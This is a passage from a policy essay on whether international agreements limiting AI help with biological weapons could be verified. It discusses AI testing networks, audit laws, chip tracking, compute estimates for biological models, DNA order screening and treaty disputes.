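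UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats a lesson from earlier rounds that "small methodological changes can have a large impact". In the third exercise, members used two AI models to grade the fraud and leakage tests, and these disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, usually by being too lenient. In the hacking tests, raising the setting that controls randomness made one model worse and barely affected the other. The full report and UK AISI's summary differ on which model got worse.

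The published results don't show how closely two institutes would agree if each tested the same model independently. Members mostly divided the work, with each institute changing a different setting. That was a reasonable way to study methods, but in a dispute over a red line, the parties would first ask whether a second tester could reproduce the result.

The Network's 2026 documents leave many questions about audits open. In February, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* recorded agreement on principles such as clear objectives and repeatable methods. Members had not agreed on what information testers should share or how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The July guidance covers only automated tests, leaving out red-teaming, expert assessment, agents, trials with human participants and the interpretation of results. UK AISI's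 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

The Network itself cannot force a developer to hand over a model. The British and American institutes began by testing models that companies submitted voluntarily, and The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that the British one had struggled to get access despite promises from eight developers. The European Union is the exception, because its AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models on the EU market and fine companies that refuse.

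### Proposals for audits with consequences

Illinois has gone further than most governments by requiring audits by law. From January 2028, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The auditor must receive unredacted materials, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The public and the state authorities get a redacted report.

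This is a useful precedent for auditors' access and independence, but the auditor checks whether a company complies with rules about its own safety framework. The company sets the thresholds in that framework, so it could pass the audit with a model that another country considers over the limit. Many biological AI models would also fall below the law's compute threshold.

An audit also needs an agreed response to a bad result. Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, proposes choosing warning signs in advance and pairing each with an action (*I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, 2026). One such sign is evidence that a person without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert's judgement. Panjabi wants independent evaluators to look for this before a model is released. The voluntary accord that President Trump and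 AI companies signed in October 2026 also calls for independent assessments, but largely leaves the companies to decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

The INHR group asks governments to make safety evaluations regular, build their own red teams and share standards for testing. It also proposes a way to give BWC members expert advice on AI. It does not propose international inspections, which may help explain why Chinese, American and Russian institutions endorsed it. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats preventing misuse as one part of a defence that also includes detecting outbreaks, tracing their source and recovering from them. With those defences in place, a missed violation would do less damage, so a country could accept a less certain audit.

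### Should the Network become an inspectorate?

Supporters of a larger role for the Network can point out that it already exists, while BWC members have gone half a century without creating an inspectorate. The Network's members employ people who know how to test advanced models, and they have started to agree on methods. ISED considers the member organisations well suited to keeping hidden test sets, which any agreement would need someone to do.

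The main objection is that China would have little reason to accept the inspectorate's findings. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the American institute takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will advocate for US interests. Those aims are reasonable in a scientific network, but they make the institute poorly suited to judge a rival's compliance. Several of the network's members are also home to companies that the inspectorate would have to examine.

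Turning the Network into an inspectorate could damage its current work. Companies that share models voluntarily would have reason to share less if a bad score could lead to sanctions, and members might stop discussing the weaknesses of their own tests. Admitting China would answer only part of the objection, because most members would still lack the powers of access they need.

A more realistic role is to supply methods others can use. American and Chinese testers could adopt a common protocol through the bilateral dialogue announced in September, try it on a model both can download, and see whether their scores agree. They could do this with harmless biology questions, before either government had to reveal a dangerous test or open a private model to the other.

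## Could a hidden model be found, and do the skeptics have the better case?

Audits cover only the models a verifier knows about. A government that wanted to break an AI-bio red line could show auditors a harmless model and hide a dangerous one. Several skeptics think this makes an agreement pointless or even harmful.

James Lewis, a technology-policy specialist at the Center for European Policy Analysis, made one of the broadest cases against an agreement in CEPA's online journal, *Bandwidth*. He argues that rivals accept limits only when they share a sense of threat, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and he sees nothing comparable for AI. China, in his view, believes it can manage the risks without slowing down. An agreement might also need performance thresholds, like the missile range and payload thresholds in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement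 among countries that export missile technology. Lewis doesn't think anyone understands AI well enough yet to write limits that would last.

Biology makes verification harder because the same equipment can serve a brewery or a weapons programme, and outsiders struggle to tell which unless the host lets them in. Lewis also warns that China may negotiate mainly to slow the United States. He says that in past talks on conventional weapons, China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons and left out its own.

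Lewis's example of misleading remote evidence is the American missile strike on a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan in August 1998. He writes that satellite images and soil samples had seemed to link the plant to biological weapons, but the United States suspected a link to chemical weapons. President Clinton, in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Military Action Against Terrorist Sites* (1998), said the plant was producing "materials for chemical weapons". The main physical evidence was a soil sample that appeared to contain an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. American officials later conceded that their case was weaker than they had first claimed.

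The corrected example still supports Lewis's point about remote evidence. A nerve-agent ingredient is more distinctive than most things a vaccine laboratory would leave in the soil, and people still drew the wrong conclusion from it. But the case also supports inspections. Sudan asked the United Nations to investigate the site, and the United States opposed the request.

China's government has agreed to talks with Washington, which weakens Lewis's argument that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, although the talks set no limits. His objection about thresholds is stronger, but a threshold can be useful even if it has to change. The members of the missile regime, for example, have revised their list of controlled equipment many times.

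Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, go further and call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary. They argue that inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can write a legal brief and help design a protein without any visible change in what a country owns. They expect American law to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party protects its developers from it. They would rather deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, are milder and want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices.

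Soviet conduct under the BWC shows that the worry about cheating is reasonable. But Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody can inspect computing power, because export controls also depend on knowing where chips go. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could use the same tracking to support a treaty. They would need more than that tracking, though, because a treaty would also have to cover the chips China already has or makes for itself.

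The fear of being slowed down is also a weaker objection to some AI-bio red lines than to a general cap on AI. A chatbot that refuses to help with biological weapons can still write software, so the refusals would do little to slow an American company competing with Chinese ones, while a strict limit on training compute would slow it far more.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) supports limited monitoring but points out that the records used to reassure a rival also give it intelligence, a problem that better technology may not solve. A monitor who checks the size of a training run might learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. The inspected government therefore restricts access, and opponents of the deal in the other country cite the resulting gaps to demand more intrusive checks. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year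 to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) offers the best reply to the skeptics, which starts with tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record the chips as they leave, check a random sample in each declared data centre, and install cameras to show that none are removed. But millions of older chips are already in use, and nobody has tracked them centrally.

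Searching for buildings would be less reliable because a cluster of 5,000 chips needs only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers can spread even large training runs over clusters too small to register.

Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check what the chips are used for, which their location doesn't show. The operator declares every job, and the verifier repeats a sample of them on computers that both sides trust. If the declared jobs use nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large secret training run.

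*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself. The table lists the three layers that need new technology, then the three that rely on people. It also includes inspections, which Baker and colleagues treat as a supplement.

| Method | How it would work | Readiness | Main weakness |
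|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Basic versions exist, but need years of work to resist a state | A government may tamper with the chip or distrust its maker |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared job | Still to be built and tested | The device could leak secrets |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured activity has to match the declared jobs | Still to be built and tested | Needs trusted computers to repeat sample jobs |
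| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Possible now | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Possible now | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | Exists now | Agencies may be unable to share their evidence |
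| Data-centre inspections | Inspectors count chips and check seals and cameras | Possible now, with access | Misses sites that nobody has declared or suspected |

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would take at least two years to develop chips that could securely prove their location. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof case, fitted beside existing chips, might take one or two years to develop and another to mass-produce. Those periods begin when somebody funds the work, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific technical problems were receiving little or no research.

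Scher and Thiergart respond to these delays by arguing that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors can enter a building to count chips that can't prove their own location, and they can watch a model being tested in person if there is no secure way to test it remotely. This is technically sound, but it replaces an engineering problem with a political one, since rivals would have to grant access and Lewis expects them to refuse. Scher and Thiergart assume worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but no government has shown such will over AI and biology.

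A treaty could at least secure countries' consent to verification in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as nuclear inspectors can. A government could still refuse, but other countries could respond without first proving what it was hiding.

### How small a biological model can be

These methods suit the largest general-purpose models. They work much less well for biological AI models, as a rough calculation shows. A modern high-end AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Dividing the total number of operations by the combined speed of the chips gives the training time:

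- 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips: 10²⁴ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days
- 10²¹ FLOP on one eight-chip server: 10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = about 310,000 seconds, or 3.6 days

*Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a February 2026 survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, covers 1,196 models. Few of them have compute estimates. Most of those that do are specialised biological models, and the reported estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

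A US executive order of October 2023 took account of the difference by requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but lowering the threshold to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order did not ban these runs, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified a protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, that exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six. Its developers were Chinese, so the order would not have covered them.

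| Training compute | One eight-chip server | 1,000 chips | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 3.6 days | 42 minutes | Well within the range of published biological models |
| 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 11 days | 2 hours | Roughly AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures |
| 10²³ FLOP | 1 year | 3 days | The 2023 US threshold for biological models |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 years | 17 days | xTrimoPGLM-100B |
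| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10 years | 29 days | The largest biological models in the survey |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 990 years | 8 years | The audit threshold in Illinois |

Baker and colleagues designed their system for work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for three months perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is more than any biological model in Epoch AI's range. A stricter proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would verify compute limits by tracking chips. It would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be registered, according to Rahman. The eight-chip server in the table is half that size.

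Accounting for a data centre's computation has a similar problem. A data centre with 10,000 chips performs about 10²⁵ useful operations in a month. If its declared jobs accounted for 99% of them, the missing 1% would be 10²³ operations, enough to train a hundred models of 10²¹ FLOP each. An inspector looking for a secret frontier chatbot could reasonably ignore that gap.

Whistleblowers are also less likely when a project is small. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%, compared with about 10% for a team of ten. Both figures are probably too high for a secret state project, because colleagues influence one another and a government would choose them for their loyalty.

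Inspectors could lower the registration limit until it covered single servers, but they would then have to monitor universities, hospitals and drug companies around the world. Even that might work poorly, since biological models are limited more by data than by compute, according to Epoch AI. The skeptics are therefore right about small biological models, although Lewis, Dodge and Hochberg hardly discuss how little computing power those models need.

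The skeptics' case is weaker for leading general-purpose models. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies 100,000 chips for about a month, and a project of that size would be hard to hide because chip records, satellite images, power companies or its own staff could reveal it. Hiding a model of the same ability may get easier, since the compute needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

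### Open weights and later retraining

A government might avoid secretly training a model from scratch by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on its own data, which usually takes far less compute. This is ordinary scientific practice. In Epoch AI's survey, 253 of the 1,196 models were adaptations of existing ones.

Open-weight models are easier to verify in one respect, because every government can test the same file without asking the developer for access. But the results apply only to the model as released. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, and of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, removed certain viral sequences from the training data to make misuse harder. Epoch AI warns that users can restore a missing ability by retraining such a model on the excluded data.

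An auditor with white-box access can try the same retraining before release and measure how much effort it takes, but a failed attempt would not show that nobody else could succeed. Most biological models don't get even a basic check. Only 3% of the models in the survey had a reported risk assessment or test for dangerous abilities, and excluding frontier language models, only 1.4% had any documented safeguard.

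### Screening DNA orders

Since many models would escape detection, it makes sense to look for misuse later, when someone tries to turn a design into a physical organism. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check the customer's identity. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list this screening and laboratory regulation among their preventive measures. Screening applies whether the buyer used a declared model, a hidden one or a textbook.

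Screening is still far from dependable. It is voluntary in most countries. When MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with the FBI's approval, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. AI can also make a design harder for screening programs to recognize. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned toxins had passed several of these programs. After updates, the programs caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins judged most likely to work.

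Some of this checking could happen earlier, inside the design software. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a prototype that screens the designs AI agents produce, limits access according to risk and attaches a signed record to each approved design. In a test, one of its filters caught 72% of the risky sequences and wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless ones. A supplier could check orders without a signed record more closely. But anyone who controls a hidden model can leave the filter out, so this is mainly a safeguard for honest laboratories and companies.

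DNA screening is a good partial substitute for AI verification against a novice or a small group that has to buy materials, but it works poorly against a state, which can make DNA in its own laboratories. Inspectors also can't tell from a clean order history whether a model stays below a capability limit. Compliance with the screening rule itself is much easier to check, because an inspector can place disguised test orders and see which suppliers fill them.

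### After a suspected violation

Suppose a defector reports that a government has trained a secret model to help design pathogens. The government denies it and lets in inspectors, who find an ordinary laboratory with an empty server. Deleting a model is much easier than dismantling a factory, and another copy may exist elsewhere. The accusers would have to decide whether to trust the defector without the kind of physical evidence that exposed Iraq's weapons program.

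The BWC already has unresolved disputes. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violating it, while Russia accuses the United States of violating it through laboratories in Ukraine. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason for keeping an AI agreement if governments have no technical means of stopping each other's training runs. Similar disputes could weaken that incentive, because an accusation does limited damage when the accused government's allies don't believe it.

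A government that believes its rival is cheating may want to leave the treaty. The BWC lets a member withdraw with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, but none has done so. The lack of withdrawals is weak evidence of compliance, since the Soviet Union cheated while remaining a member. Withdrawal can also cause a dispute. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't recognise it. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty, while accusing the United States of violating it.

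For an agreement that caps training compute, Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Four months is the fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far, and the notice period is meant to give members time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The period makes less sense for biology, because in four months the eight-chip server could train more than 30 models of 10²¹ FLOP, one after another.

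Daley recommends that countries agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and how they would respond, for example with closer inspection first and then by suspending access to each other's markets. This approach works well when evidence is disputed, because requesting another inspection requires less proof than imposing a sanction. Governments could also step up outbreak monitoring and vaccine preparation without first deciding whether the accused is guilty, although a suspicious rival may see new biodefence work as a threat.
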